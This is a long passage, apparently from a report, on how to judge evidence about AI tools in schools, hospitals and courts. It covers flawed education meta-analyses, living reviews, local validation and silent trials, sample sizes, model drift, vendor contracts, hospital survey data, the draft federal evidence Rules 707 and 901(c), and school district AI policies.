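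The correction can't fix bad comparisons. If a study compares AI tutoring with no tutoring, its result is misleading even if researchers publish every such study, so 0.196 is not a reliable estimate of what AI does for learning. The 1,840 results also mix many kinds of AI and ways of using it. Beth Tipton of Northwestern University made a similar objection to the original meta-analyses, comparing them to asking whether mathematics education works. Bartoš and colleagues looked for types of use that consistently helped and found none.

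The best-known of the flawed papers took almost a year to be retracted. In May 2025 Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published a meta-analysis of 51 studies and reported that ChatGPT had large or moderate benefits for students. Within a month people had opened it online almost 400,000 times, according to 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026). The journal retracted it in April 2026 because of discrepancies in the analysis, after two Norwegian scholars complained. ChatGPT had been out for only two and a half years when the paper appeared. The researcher Ilkka Tuomi pointed out that a decent study usually takes many months to set up and another year or more to publish, so the 51 probably included many rushed studies.

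Code Acts in Education's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education* describes an independent check by Alyssa Lawson and colleagues of the studies behind this meta-analysis and one other paper. In most of the studies, the ChatGPT group and the comparison group had not received similar teaching. Anyone who reads the original studies can see that kind of fault, but a reader of the meta-analysis sees only the average.

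A living review can drop a study that a journal withdraws, and the EPPI Centre, for example, excludes retracted articles. An ordinary review published in 2025 that cited Wang and Fan will go on citing them. But somebody has to find the fault first, by reading the studies critically. The 97 papers that reached the Stanford team's researchers all looked like causal studies at first sight, but the team rejected two thirds of them. It also reviewed the trials themselves instead of relying on other people's meta-analyses.

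Ben Williamson of the University of Edinburgh worries, in a post on Code Acts in Education, that technology companies will fill the gap left by poor academic research. Google has already run trials of its Gemini tutor, including the one in Sierra Leone. That trial was randomised and larger than most of the others, so the Stanford team was right to include it. A school should still treat it as a vendor's study and look for a repeat by someone else.

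### How far AI can do the work

Authors give up on living reviews partly because there is so much screening to do, and software can take over some of it. Song and colleagues found 24 studies of such software, covering 34 tools. Twelve of the tools were AI tools that worked without human intervention, and the other 22 needed people to check or decide at important steps. Twenty of the tools helped to extract data from studies or judge their risk of bias, and only one helped to publish an update.

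The two main measures are easy to misread. *Recall* is the share of the relevant studies that a tool finds, and it averaged 96% across nine studies. Reviewers care most about recall, because nobody may ever notice a missed study. The average hides some variation, since it uses the midpoint for studies that reported a range. *Precision* is the share of the tool's picks that are relevant, and it ranged from 0.2% to 100%. At 0.2%, a reviewer has to read 500 papers to find one that belongs, so a tool with excellent recall can still save hardly any work.

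Newer language models seem to do better. In one test that Natarajan and colleagues describe, GPT-4o kept every study that human reviewers eventually included and would have cut the screening work by 65–85%. In another, GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus each extracted data from studies. They agreed on 87% of the items, and 94% of those shared answers were correct. A person would know to check the items where the models disagreed, but would have no such prompt to check the 6% of shared answers that were wrong. Current models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a review team still needs to measure how many.

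At Stanford, Gemini rejected 104 papers that no researcher then read. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini may have rejected good studies. Reading a random sample of the rejected papers would show roughly how many. The makers of another screening tool, LitQuest, did this for seven reviews and found no mistakes in their sample.

Faster screening doesn't remove the other delays. Cochrane's authors were waiting for editors, and some had lost their funding. *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis* counted 65 tools and likewise found far fewer studies on searching for research or analysing it than on screening and extracting data. The education meta-analyses went wrong in judging whether comparisons were fair, and people still need to check automated ratings of fairness, such as Gemini's.

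### Current and careful

The EPPI Centre can publish a version of its review 67 days after a search because its labels describe each study's topic without rating its quality. The Stanford team does rate quality, and in November it published a review of papers up to the end of June. It saved time by accepting preprints, and it labels only two of the 32 new studies as peer-reviewed. At least two of its own researchers reviewed each study discussed in the findings, which is a reasonable substitute for journal review and seems better than what some of the education journals provided.

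Frequent updating also raises the risk of a false positive. Suppose a tool has no effect, and reviewers test for one each time new data arrive, accepting a 5% risk of a false positive in each test. The chance that at least one test will wrongly show an effect is about 14% after five equally spaced tests and about 19% after ten. Natarajan and colleagues describe methods that correct for this. They add that a correction may be unnecessary if a review only summarises the best current evidence, but can matter when a result triggers a decision. For example, a district might plan to buy a tutoring program as soon as a living review shows a benefit. It would do better to wait until the next version also shows the benefit.

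Reviewers can also stay both current and careful by publishing short updates between full reports. The International AI Safety Report, which a large panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes for governments, came out in full in January 2025 and again in February 2026. In between, the panel issued two short updates, one in October 2025 on new AI capabilities and one in November on safeguards. The Stanford team does something similar. Its November review updates the one from March, and a comprehensive review is due in spring 2027. In an interim update, reviewers can warn readers that a finding is in doubt before they have had time to settle the question.

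Narrow questions are also easier to keep up with. A review of whether AI helps pupils learn has to cover thousands of papers that are too different to combine. Limiting it to whether AI tutors that withhold answers improve unaided test scores in secondary mathematics would leave a few dozen. A small team could read those properly and check for new ones every month. The narrower review would also be more useful to a school choosing such a tutor.

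A review can't be more up to date than the studies in it. The newest papers in the Stanford update date from June 2026, and several tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Neither of these two reviews covers courts. A hospital that wants to know about one product, such as Epic's drafting tool, may find no study of the current version in any review.

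## Testing and monitoring a tool on site

When no published study covers the version of a tool on sale, an institution can test that version on its own cases. *Local validation* means doing this before staff start to rely on the tool and again at intervals afterwards. This is the only evidence that comes from the institution's own staff, records and settings, but collecting it takes people's time, and a small test can miss a lot.

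### The case for testing at every site

Medical researchers often test a prediction model on patients from hospitals that supplied none of its training data, which is called external validation. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that good results at one or two such hospitals reveal little about how the model will perform at another. Many models rely partly on how a hospital delivers care, which varies, so they would question how a model for predicting readmissions could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

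One proposal is for each site to test the tool itself. The site first runs it on past cases with known outcomes. During a silent period, the tool then processes current patients, and the hospital stores the output and compares it with what doctors find but does not act on it. After launch, the site repeats the checks for as long as it uses the tool.

A longer version of the argument, *All models are local* (2023), adds that external validation may not be necessary. That goes too far for a buyer, because results from elsewhere are still the easiest way to rule out a bad tool before clinicians spend hours on it. The proposal also assumes that a site can retune the model on its own data, as hospitals can with Epic's second sepsis model. A hospital that buys a drafting tool usually can't, so after a bad result it can only restrict the tool, press the vendor for a fix or drop it.

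### Past cases

Stanford Health Care started with past cases when it built a tool to identify surgical patients who also need a hospital physician's care. *Deployment and Evaluation of an EHR-integrated, Large Language Model-Powered Tool* (Wang, Keyes and colleagues, 2026) describes how two doctors and a medical student read the charts of 232 patients and agreed on the right answer for each. The team then ran five OpenAI models in the tool, and four matched the agreed answer in 94–96% of cases. GPT-4o mini matched it in 71% and found only 23% of the patients who qualified. GPT-5, the newest of the five, did no better than o3-mini, which Stanford chose partly because it cost less. A hospital that picked its model from a general ranking could have paid more without getting better results.

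These scores probably overstate the tool's performance a little, because the team also refined its instructions to the model during this stage. The usual remedy is to set some cases aside for the final test. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, a study at a London hospital group, did this but had only nine cases left to test on.

The choice of past cases for the test also matters. In the week that Mehri and colleagues studied in Groningen, the hospital discharged 1,065 patients, but only 300 had a finished letter from a doctor. The missing letters may well have belonged to the longest and most complicated stays, where a draft is most likely to leave something out. A hospital can avoid missing such cases by taking every discharge in order and waiting for the late letters.

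### Silent trials

In a silent trial, as *STEP* (2026) defines it, a frozen version of the system runs on live cases in the place where staff will use it, and clinicians can't see its output. *The silent trial* describes one for a model, not a language model, that predicted which infants with a swollen kidney had a blockage. The model's AUROC was 0.90 at first but 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than chance. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the balance between left and right kidneys, and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for this, the model scored 0.85–0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial patients. The failure harmed nobody, because no doctor had seen the predictions.

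Silent trials can take months. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London silently ran a model that predicts length of stay for half a year, on 1,052 admissions, according to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*. The quality of the trials also varies. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 from 2015 to 2025, and relatively few reported checking the output against what clinicians on site had established. There are no formal guidelines yet, but a project called CANAIRI is working on some, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

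*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends the same method for high-risk uses of language models. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* tested a version of it at one hospital, comparing a model's advice with what doctors had prescribed in 493 past admissions. The model followed prescribing rules fixed in advance more closely than the doctors did. The researchers warn that this is not evidence that patients would have done better.

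Stanford's surgical tool went live without a silent stage, so doctors saw its advice from the start. By February 2026 it had sorted 6,193 cases, and doctors had recorded their own decision in 1,077 of them. The tool still flagged 94% of the patients whom doctors wanted to co-manage. But it correctly ruled out only 74% of the patients they didn't, down from at least 95% on past cases. This was partly because it hadn't been given some of the rules, such as the one excluding patients going to intensive care from the service.

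The answers used to check the tool had also become less reliable. For the past cases, three people had read the charts and agreed on the answers. In live use, the tool was checked against the choices busy doctors clicked, and doctors' routine decisions on the past cases had missed 45% of the patients who qualified. When Wang and colleagues reread 15 supposed false alarms that never led to a consultation, six of the patients clearly met the criteria. The true fall was therefore probably smaller than the measured one.

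A silent trial can't show what staff will do with a tool's advice, so finding that out requires a period of supervised live use afterwards. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 16 clinics in Kenya, where doctors reviewed 1,469 records from a tool in daily use. They judged the tool's advice actively harmful in 115 cases, and in 67 of those the harmful advice ended up in the final record.

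### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a doctor checks 100 drafts and finds no serious error. If the true error rate were 3%, the chance of 100 clean drafts would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%. A rate much above 3% is therefore unlikely, but any lower rate remains possible. The rule of dividing three by the number of cases comes from this calculation.

| Cases checked | Serious errors found | True rate the result allows |
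|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | Up to about 6% |
| 100 | 0 | Up to about 3% |
| 300 | 0 | Up to about 1% |
| 3,000 | 0 | Up to about 0.1% |
| 100 | 6 | About 3% to 12% |
| 300 | 18 | About 4% to 9% |

The London study tested only nine cases, so even a perfect result would have been consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 28%. In Groningen, both reviewers distrusted the same 9 of the 292 machine-written drafts, which fits a true rate of about 1.5% to 6%. The Kenyan review was large enough to narrow the rate of harmful advice to between 6.5% and 9.3%.

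The ranges are valid only if the cases are typical and don't resemble each other too closely. A hundred drafts from one ward, written from the same few doctors' notes, provide less evidence than a hundred from across the hospital.

### Why performance shifts

A tool that passed its tests in March can do worse in September even if nobody has touched it, because its inputs have changed. For medical imaging, *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) attributes this mostly to small changes such as a new scanning protocol or a replaced machine, along with changes in the local patients. In a school, the inputs can change because new students arrive every year and sometimes because a textbook is replaced.

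Changes in workflow have similar effects. At Stanford, some of the surgical tool's false alarms came from operations that staff had switched from inpatient to outpatient on the day of surgery. If hospital staff started writing shorter ward notes, a summarising tool would have less information to use.

The vendor may also change the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

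A dated snapshot of a model is supposed to stay the same, but it may not always do so. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) ran one experiment on the same dated version of GPT-4o eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June, and got opposite results in the two months. The paper concludes that the model had silently changed. That is one small case, and a change elsewhere in OpenAI's service might look the same from outside. Rerunning a few dozen test cases every month would still be an easy precaution.

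Some apparent drift is only chance. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a piece of code written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and takes this as a sign of a silent change. But the paper on disposition drift cites an earlier study in which the same version, when asked again, gave a different answer 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another.

### Checking an update

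*RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on a fixed set of cases and on a fresh one. The fixed set shows what the update changed, and the fresh set shows how well the new version handles newer cases. *RADE* also suggests measuring the share of cases whose outcome changed, for better or worse, because those are the ones to inspect.

Suppose a hospital has 300 marked cases, and the old version of its drafting tool got 270 right. The new version fixes 12 of the old errors but gets 4 cases wrong that the old version got right, so it scores 278. The 284 cases with unchanged results don't help decide which version is better. If the update made no real difference, each of the other 16 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Sixteen tosses give a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 4 about 8% of the time (p ≈ 0.08), so the result only suggests that the new version is better.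 With 13 fixed and 3 broken, p would be about 0.02.

Testing both versions on the same cases makes a difference between them much easier to detect. If the hospital had used a different set of 300 cases for each version, scores of 270 and 278 would have given a p-value of about 0.25.

If a tool's results differ between runs on 2.8–7.0% of cases, 300 cases would show between 8 and 21 changes even without an update. The hospital should first run the old version twice to see how much it varies. Someone should also read the four broken drafts, whatever the p-value. If one now omits a blood thinner, the hospital has a reason to hold back the update, even though an average wouldn't show the omission.

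### Monitoring and its cost

Stanford has one of the fullest published routines for testing and monitoring an AI tool. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, a system that lets language models read patients' records. For each fixed task, the hospital keeps a set of cases with answers that clinicians have agreed on. It adds clinicians' corrections from daily use to the set, and reruns the set whenever a model is due for an update or retirement. Staff also periodically extract data for some of the same patients again to check whether the records feeding the tool have changed.

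Free conversation is harder to monitor. The team broke 719 summaries from the chat tool into single facts and checked them against the patients' records. The average summary had 2.33 claims that the record contradicted or didn't support. Yet two thirds of the feedback from users was positive, and only about 5% of users gave any. A hospital that waits for complaints will therefore miss most errors, and complaints may also become rarer over time. Griot's *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records* found that feedback at the Saint-Luc hospital in Brussels fell once a pilot turned into routine use.

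*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) suggests tracking how much staff edit the output and how often they accept it, which software can log at almost no cost. Few edits can mean that the drafts are good or that staff aren't reading them carefully. Staff's impressions of a tool need checking as well. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a ten-week pilot of another Stanford tool, which drafts discharge summaries. Doctors thought it saved them more than ten minutes per summary, but the record system's logs showed a saving of three minutes at most.

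Most of the cost of testing is people's time. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports on an AI scribe made by Canvas Medical, where several of the paper's authors work. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours over five months writing marking criteria for 823 cases. At about $100 an hour, the rate the paper's figures imply, their time was worth about $92,000. Testing each new version then cost about $3,600 in computing. Four versions with different prompts and structure all had median scores of 83–84%, and the score rose to about 95% when the company moved to newer models. A vendor that tests this way can tell its customers how an update changed the tool's performance.

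A hospital checking one purchased tool needs less marking time. If each case takes 18 minutes, the median in that study, 300 cases take 90 hours, or 180 if two people mark each one.

Even well-resourced hospitals don't always publish on-site tests of a tool's performance. Duke's *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) says that expanding from a pilot to the whole institution requires ongoing monitoring, but new tests of the tool's performance are outside its scope.

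### Contract terms

None of this works if the vendor can replace the model overnight. Four terms would let a buyer carry out the checks described here.

| Term | What to ask for | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Written notice, perhaps 60 days, before the vendor changes the model, the prompt, the filters or the documents the tool searches | Staff can't fit 90 hours of checking into a week |
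| Access to the old version | Both versions side by side during the notice period, and a way back if the new one does worse | A before-and-after check needs a "before" |
| Right to test | A test copy, enough use to run the cases several times, and export of every output | Staff can then test without touching real records |
| Right to publish | Freedom to share results, good or bad, with other institutions and the public | Pooled testing depends on it |

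A vendor can't promise more notice than it gets from its own supplier. OpenAI gives six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, so a vendor using one of those models can promise 60 days. Urgent security fixes need an exception, with notice on the same day and a test afterwards. A small clinic may not get these terms on its own, and would do better negotiating through a purchasing group.

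The alternative is to run the model in-house. Saint-Luc does this with Qwen3-235B, which anyone can download (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025). No outside company can change the hospital's copy without its knowledge. Few small institutions have the computers or staff to do the same.

The institution owns its marked cases and can keep using them when it changes products. Stanford switched off its discharge tool in April 2026, shortly before its records supplier introduced a similar one. A hospital in that position can test the replacement on cases its doctors have already reviewed.

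### Courts and schools

Hospital staff can check a discharge summary against the patient's record, but a legal research question may have several defensible answers. A court should therefore mark each answer on separate points that people can agree on. Clerks could take about 100 questions from closed cases and list the rulings that a good answer to each must mention. They would then mark separately whether each case the tool cites exists, supports the point and is still good law, and whether any listed ruling is missing. They should also include some questions with no authority on point, to see whether the tool invents one.

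Software can do some of the marking. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) describes a method in which clinicians list the key facts a summary should contain, and several language models vote on whether each one appears. A court could use a law librarian's list of rulings in the same way, provided that someone compares the software's marks with a person's on a sample. A silent trial is also simple to arrange. One clerk researches a live question as usual while another puts it to the tool, and they compare results only after the first has finished. The answer key needs a date, because a new ruling can make a correct answer wrong even if the tool has not changed.

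A school can't run an AI tutor silently, since it does nothing until a pupil talks to it, but teachers can act as pupils, using real mistakes from past homework with the names removed. Two teachers who don't know which version they are reading could mark each conversation on whether the tutor found the misunderstanding, gave away the answer, got the subject right and suited the pupil's age. If the two often disagree, the criteria need rewriting before the school relies on the scores. The next step is to try the tutor in one supervised class.

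These checks can show that a tutor behaves sensibly, but not that pupils learn from it. One school would struggle to show on its own that a tutor helps pupils learn. Two classes of 30 are much weaker evidence than 60 separate pupils, because the pupils in each class share a teacher. Most districts should leave the question of learning to larger trials and use their own time to check how the tutor behaves.

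### Small institutions and rare harms

Most institutions don't have data scientists in their IT department, as Stanford does, but some small ones still manage to test their tools. Nakano and Imura (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, evaluated a commercial AI service combined with Excel macros at a 290-bed hospital in Kyoto, looking at time, usability and invented content. Small tests are also good at finding common faults. If a tool fails in one case in ten, a test of 50 cases has a 99.5% chance of showing the fault at least once. A county court with five clerks could run a test of that size in a few days.

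Rare harms are a more serious problem. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 cases has a 26% chance of appearing in a test of 300, and an institution with few cases may not see it until it hurts someone. If ten hospitals each check 300 cases and combine the results, the chance rises to 95%, and no hospital does more than 90 hours of marking. The hospitals would need to use the same version of the product, define a serious error in the same way and have the right to share what they find.

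Youssef and colleagues' argument implies a limit to pooling. Ten sites can share the search for faults in the model, such as omitting certain drugs, because every site gets the same model. But each hospital has to check for itself whether the tool fits its records and routines. If nine hospitals find no errors and the tenth finds 30, the pooled error rate is 1%, while the tenth hospital's rate is 10%. A pooled test should therefore report each site's results as well as the total, and a new member should still run 50 cases of its own.

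## What hospitals, courts and schools do now

Most American hospitals that use AI to predict patients' risks say they test it. Federal judges have spent three years drafting evidence rules for AI and have adopted none. School districts can change their policies within weeks, and some of the largest have reversed theirs.

### What hospitals say about their checks

The best figures on hospitals come from a yearly survey that the American Hospital Association runs with funding from ASTP, the federal office for health technology policy. ASTP (2025) reported that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their records system in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Predictive AI here means software that sorts patients or gives them a risk score, such as Epic's sepsis alert. It excludes tools that draft text.

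Of the hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 82% had checked at least some of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias. Those shares had barely changed since 2023, but hospitals were checking more of their models.

| Share of hospitals using predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Checked all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Checked only some or a few for accuracy | 17% | 11% |
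| Checked all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Checked only some or a few for bias | 29% | 17% |
| Evaluated or monitored all or most models after introducing them | Not asked | 58% |
| Evaluated or monitored only some or a few | Not asked | 20% |

A study of the same 2023 survey seems to contradict these figures. According to Healthcare Dive, Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues found that 61% of hospitals had tested their models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% for bias. ASTP's totals for that year are 80% and 73%. Nong's team most likely counted only hospitals that tested all or most of their models. ASTP puts that group at 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias, and small differences in the sample or weighting could explain the two-point gap in accuracy. If so, it would be fair to say either that fewer than half of hospitals check for bias or that nearly three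 quarters do.

In 2024, 15% of hospitals didn't know whether anyone had checked their models for accuracy, 21% didn't know whether anyone had checked for bias, and 18% didn't know whether anyone monitored the models. Since 82% said they had checked for accuracy, only about 3% said they hadn't, which seems implausibly low. The chief information officer usually fills in the form, but ASTP found that IT staff share responsibility for evaluating AI in only 41% of hospitals, compared with 66% for dedicated committees and 60% for department heads. So the person answering is often describing other people's work. The answers also don't show how many cases a hospital used, so a check on 20 cases counts as much as one on 2,000.

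Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024, down from 58% the year before. ASTP weights the responses to match all hospitals in size, ownership and region, but weighting can't correct for hospitals that didn't respond because they had no AI to report. If the hospitals that didn't respond were half as likely to use predictive AI as those that did, the true share for 2024 would be about 54%, not 71%.

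### Rich and poor hospitals

Of hospitals that belonged to a larger system, 86% used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. A year earlier the figures were 81% and 31%, so the gap had hardly changed. Among hospitals with more than 400 beds, 96% used it, compared with 59% of those with fewer than 100.

There was a similar gap between records systems. Among the leading vendor's customers, 90% used predictive AI, compared with 50% of other vendors' customers. The vendor may not be the cause, because large hospital systems may be more likely to buy from the market leader. But 80% of the hospitals that used predictive AI got at least some of it from the maker of their records system, so for many of them adopting AI may have meant little more than switching on a feature.

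Poorer hospitals are less likely to have these tools and less likely to test the ones they have. Nong's team found more local testing at hospitals that have high profit margins, belong to larger systems or build their own models. Hospitals that buy a finished model have more need to test it, since the developer may have trained it on quite different patients, but they have fewer staff who could do so than hospitals that build their own.

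Hospitals were also more likely to test models that predict how inpatients will fare than models for billing or outpatient follow-up. Yet billing was the fastest-growing use. The share of hospitals with predictive AI that used it for billing rose from 36% to 61% in one year. An error in a billing model can lead to a wrong bill, and the patient may be the only person who checks it.

There is less data on generative AI, the kind that writes text. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports on another analysis of the 2024 survey, in which 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI in their records system and 24.7% planned to add it within a year. The headline's figure is the sum of the two, so it assumes that the hospitals planning to add generative AI would do so. TechTarget's *Survey* calls the other 43.7% "delayed adopters". Hospitals answered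 between April and September 2024, and the analysis came out in December 2025, so the figures were at least fifteen months old when they were published. They also leave out doctors who open a chatbot in a web browser, which needs no decision by the hospital.

### Guidance and disclosure rules for hospitals

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published voluntary guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It advises hospitals to set up a body to oversee AI, find out from vendors how they tested a tool, check for bias, keep monitoring after launch and report safety problems confidentially. The coalition had already dropped its plan for laboratories to vet products, so the work falls to the hospitals, including those that the survey found have the least capacity for it.

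Since January 2025, federal rules have required makers of federally certified records software to show users 31 facts about each predictive model they supply, such as which data they trained it on and how they validated it. The requirement doesn't cover models that a hospital buys separately, and about half of the hospitals with predictive AI use some from third parties. In December 2025, ASTP proposed dropping the requirement as part of a wider plan to cut regulation. A hospital that wants these facts is safer asking for them in its contract than relying on the rule.

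### The test for expert evidence

Courts have an older method of judging unfamiliar techniques. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that calls an expert must convince the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, it rests on enough facts, the expert's methods are reliable, and the expert has applied them reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges assess a method's reliability by considering whether anyone has tested it, whether other specialists have reviewed it, its known or potential error rate, whether there are standards for using it, and whether the field accepts it.

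The question about error rates is the most useful one to ask about AI and the easiest to answer misleadingly. Suppose a facial recognition program wrongly matches one in 100,000 photographs of other people. An officer could truthfully testify that its error rate is 0.001%. But if the police run a suspect's picture against a million photographs, they should expect about ten false matches. Even if the right person is in the collection, any one match has only about one chance in eleven of being correct, before the police look at other evidence.

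For its May 2026 meeting, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) collected cases in which judges have put such questions to experts who used AI. In one New York case, an expert had checked a calculation of damages with Microsoft's Copilot but couldn't recall the prompt or explain how Copilot worked. The court tried a prompt itself several times, got a different figure each time and refused to trust the calculation. In another case, a federal judge admitted an engineer's opinion because the engineer had asked ChatGPT only to confirm a finished report.

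Some lawyers argue that a judge should admit nothing that an expert can't explain step by step. That would exclude nearly all modern AI, since even its developers can't fully trace how a model reaches an answer. Others would accept good test results in place of an explanation. They borrow a comparison from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who ask whether people would rather board an untried aircraft with a detailed account of why it is safe, or one that has flown safely 100 times. The comparison favours testing, but a court should want much more than 100 successful trials, because 100 flights without a crash are consistent with a crash rate of up to about 3%, which is far too high for an airline.

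The tests also have to resemble the case. The committee's papers mention an image system that seemed to tell huskies from wolves but was really detecting snow in the background. A court could not have used its error rate on the original pictures to judge how reliable it would be on a photograph taken in summer.

### Rule 707, from publication to delay

The committee drafted Rule 707 for AI evidence that no expert presents, which Rule 702 doesn't clearly cover. The version it released for comment in August 2025 would have applied Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated evidence" whenever the same conclusion from a person would have counted as expert opinion. It exempted "simple scientific instruments" such as thermometers. The committee held hearings in January 2026 and received 59 written comments by the February deadline. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 wanted changes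 and 27 opposed it.

The two sides disagreed first about whether the problem exists yet. At the May meeting, the Justice Department's representative said the department would rather have no Rule 707, because parties aren't yet offering AI evidence without an expert and judges can already insist on one. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, replied that defenders are seeing such evidence now. She said a plain copy of a phone's contents may need no expert, but a program that reads the contents and infers who is connected to whom is doing an expert's work. Both sides have a stake, since prosecutors would offer much of this evidence and defenders would have to contest it. Nobody has counted the cases, and a count would probably miss any in which the defence never objected.

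Other critics accepted the problem but thought the existing rules could deal with it. Grimm and Grossman (2026), a former federal judge and a law professor who have written widely on AI evidence, argued in their comment that showing AI to be reliable always involves technical evidence, which Rule 702 handles best. The American Bar Association called the new rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses*, which LexVisio says it wrote partly with AI. The American College of Trial Lawyers disagreed, saying that AI output often does the job of expert testimony, so a party shouldn't escape the tests for experts by leaving the expert out. This argument seems stronger. The committee itself thinks Rule 702 may not cover a lay witness who reads out a program's answer, and if the rule does cover one, a new rule saying so would do little harm.

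People also disagreed about cost. The law firm Proskauer summarises the worry that the rule would require expensive experts and favour litigants with money. The rule would disadvantage a poor litigant who wants to offer AI evidence, but it would help a poor defendant facing such evidence, because the other side would have to pay to prove that the program works.

Some opponents feared instead that a special rule would let in AI evidence without an expert. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, the group Lawyers for Civil Justice asks whether a jury can properly weigh such evidence without an expert to cross-examine. The committee's revised draft partly addresses this concern. It would ordinarily require an expert to satisfy the judge that the system is reliable, but that expert would not have to appear before the jury. In exceptional cases, the judge could rely on other proof,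 such as convincing validation tests. The revised draft also replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", drops the exemption for simple instruments, and requires reasonable notice to the other side.

The revised note would have judges consider whether organisations independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether those evaluators and the opposing party could get access to it. Judges can already ask about both, and hospitals and schools need the same evidence.

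On 7 May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided to hear from technical experts and trial lawyers before sending the revised draft of Rule 707 out for comment. In its report for its parent committee's June meeting, it listed the rule as an information item and did not request a vote. PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026) notes that the committee scheduled a conference as part of its 15 October meeting in Boston. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

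### A deepfake rule in reserve

The committee has treated *deepfakes*, realistic fake recordings or images made with AI, differently. Today a party needs only enough evidence for a jury to find a recording genuine, which can be as little as a witness saying they recognise the people in it. Under the draft Rule 901(c), a party alleging a fake would first have to produce some real evidence of it. The other side would then have to convince the judge that the recording is more likely than not authentic.

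Judges have had little use for such a rule so far. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research body, surveyed every federal trial judge. Of the 931 who responded (45%), only 15 had dealt with a challenge to a suspected deepfake, though a narrow majority of the others still wanted the rules amended. The count covers only fakes that somebody challenged, so it doesn't measure how many went unnoticed. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026), published the day after the date set for the Boston meeting, reports warnings from OpenAI and Meta about courts' ability to tell genuine recordings from fakes.

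The committee plans to polish the text and hold it until it is needed. This would save drafting time, but the rule would still have to go through the formal stages. According to the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, even a rule published in the summer of 2026 could not have taken effect before December 2028. A year's delay makes that December 2029, which fits Bloomberg Law's estimate.

### Judges' own use of AI

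Guidance for judges about their own work has moved faster because it doesn't have to go through those stages. In July 2025 the US federal judiciary issued interim guidance allowing judges and staff to use AI. It warned them not to delegate decisions to AI, told them to check its output and encouraged each court to write its own policy. Senior judges in England and Wales published their guidance in December 2023 and revised it in April and October 2025.

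Northwestern University researchers reported in 2026 that about 60% of the 112 federal judges who answered their survey had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and roughly one in five did so weekly or daily. The researchers had approached about 500 judges, and those interested in AI may have been more willing to reply, so the share among all judges could well be lower.

Courts differ on whether to regulate lawyers' use of AI with standing orders, which apply to every case before a judge. Some judges require lawyers to disclose any use of AI. The law firm Baker Botts reports that the federal court for eastern Virginia has no such orders and deals with problems case by case, though lawyers there can still expect penalties for citing cases that don't exist. Pemberton (2026), in *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology*, describes a panel of three judges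 who discussed the shortcomings of disclosure rules and the tasks that judges should never hand over to AI. Pemberton favors practical safeguards in judges' offices over outright bans. The account comes from Everlaw, which sells AI software to litigators and would probably favor safeguards anyway, but the preference is reasonable. A ban does nothing about AI features added to research software a court already uses, and a requirement to check every citation catches clerks' mistakes as well as AI errors.

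### Policies and bans in schools

New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023, a few weeks after its release. In May the schools chancellor, David Banks, reversed the decision and wrote that the first reaction had overlooked how the technology could help pupils. Neither decision can have been based on much evidence about learning, because most of the trials that the Stanford team later reviewed had not yet been published.

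Los Angeles has changed its policy more often. It blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, launched its own short-lived chatbot in 2024 and now bars all students from AI tools. A district can act this quickly because it needs only a superintendent's decision or a board vote. But a fast decision can follow current opinion as easily as the evidence, and each reversal disrupts the work of teachers who have planned lessons around a tool.

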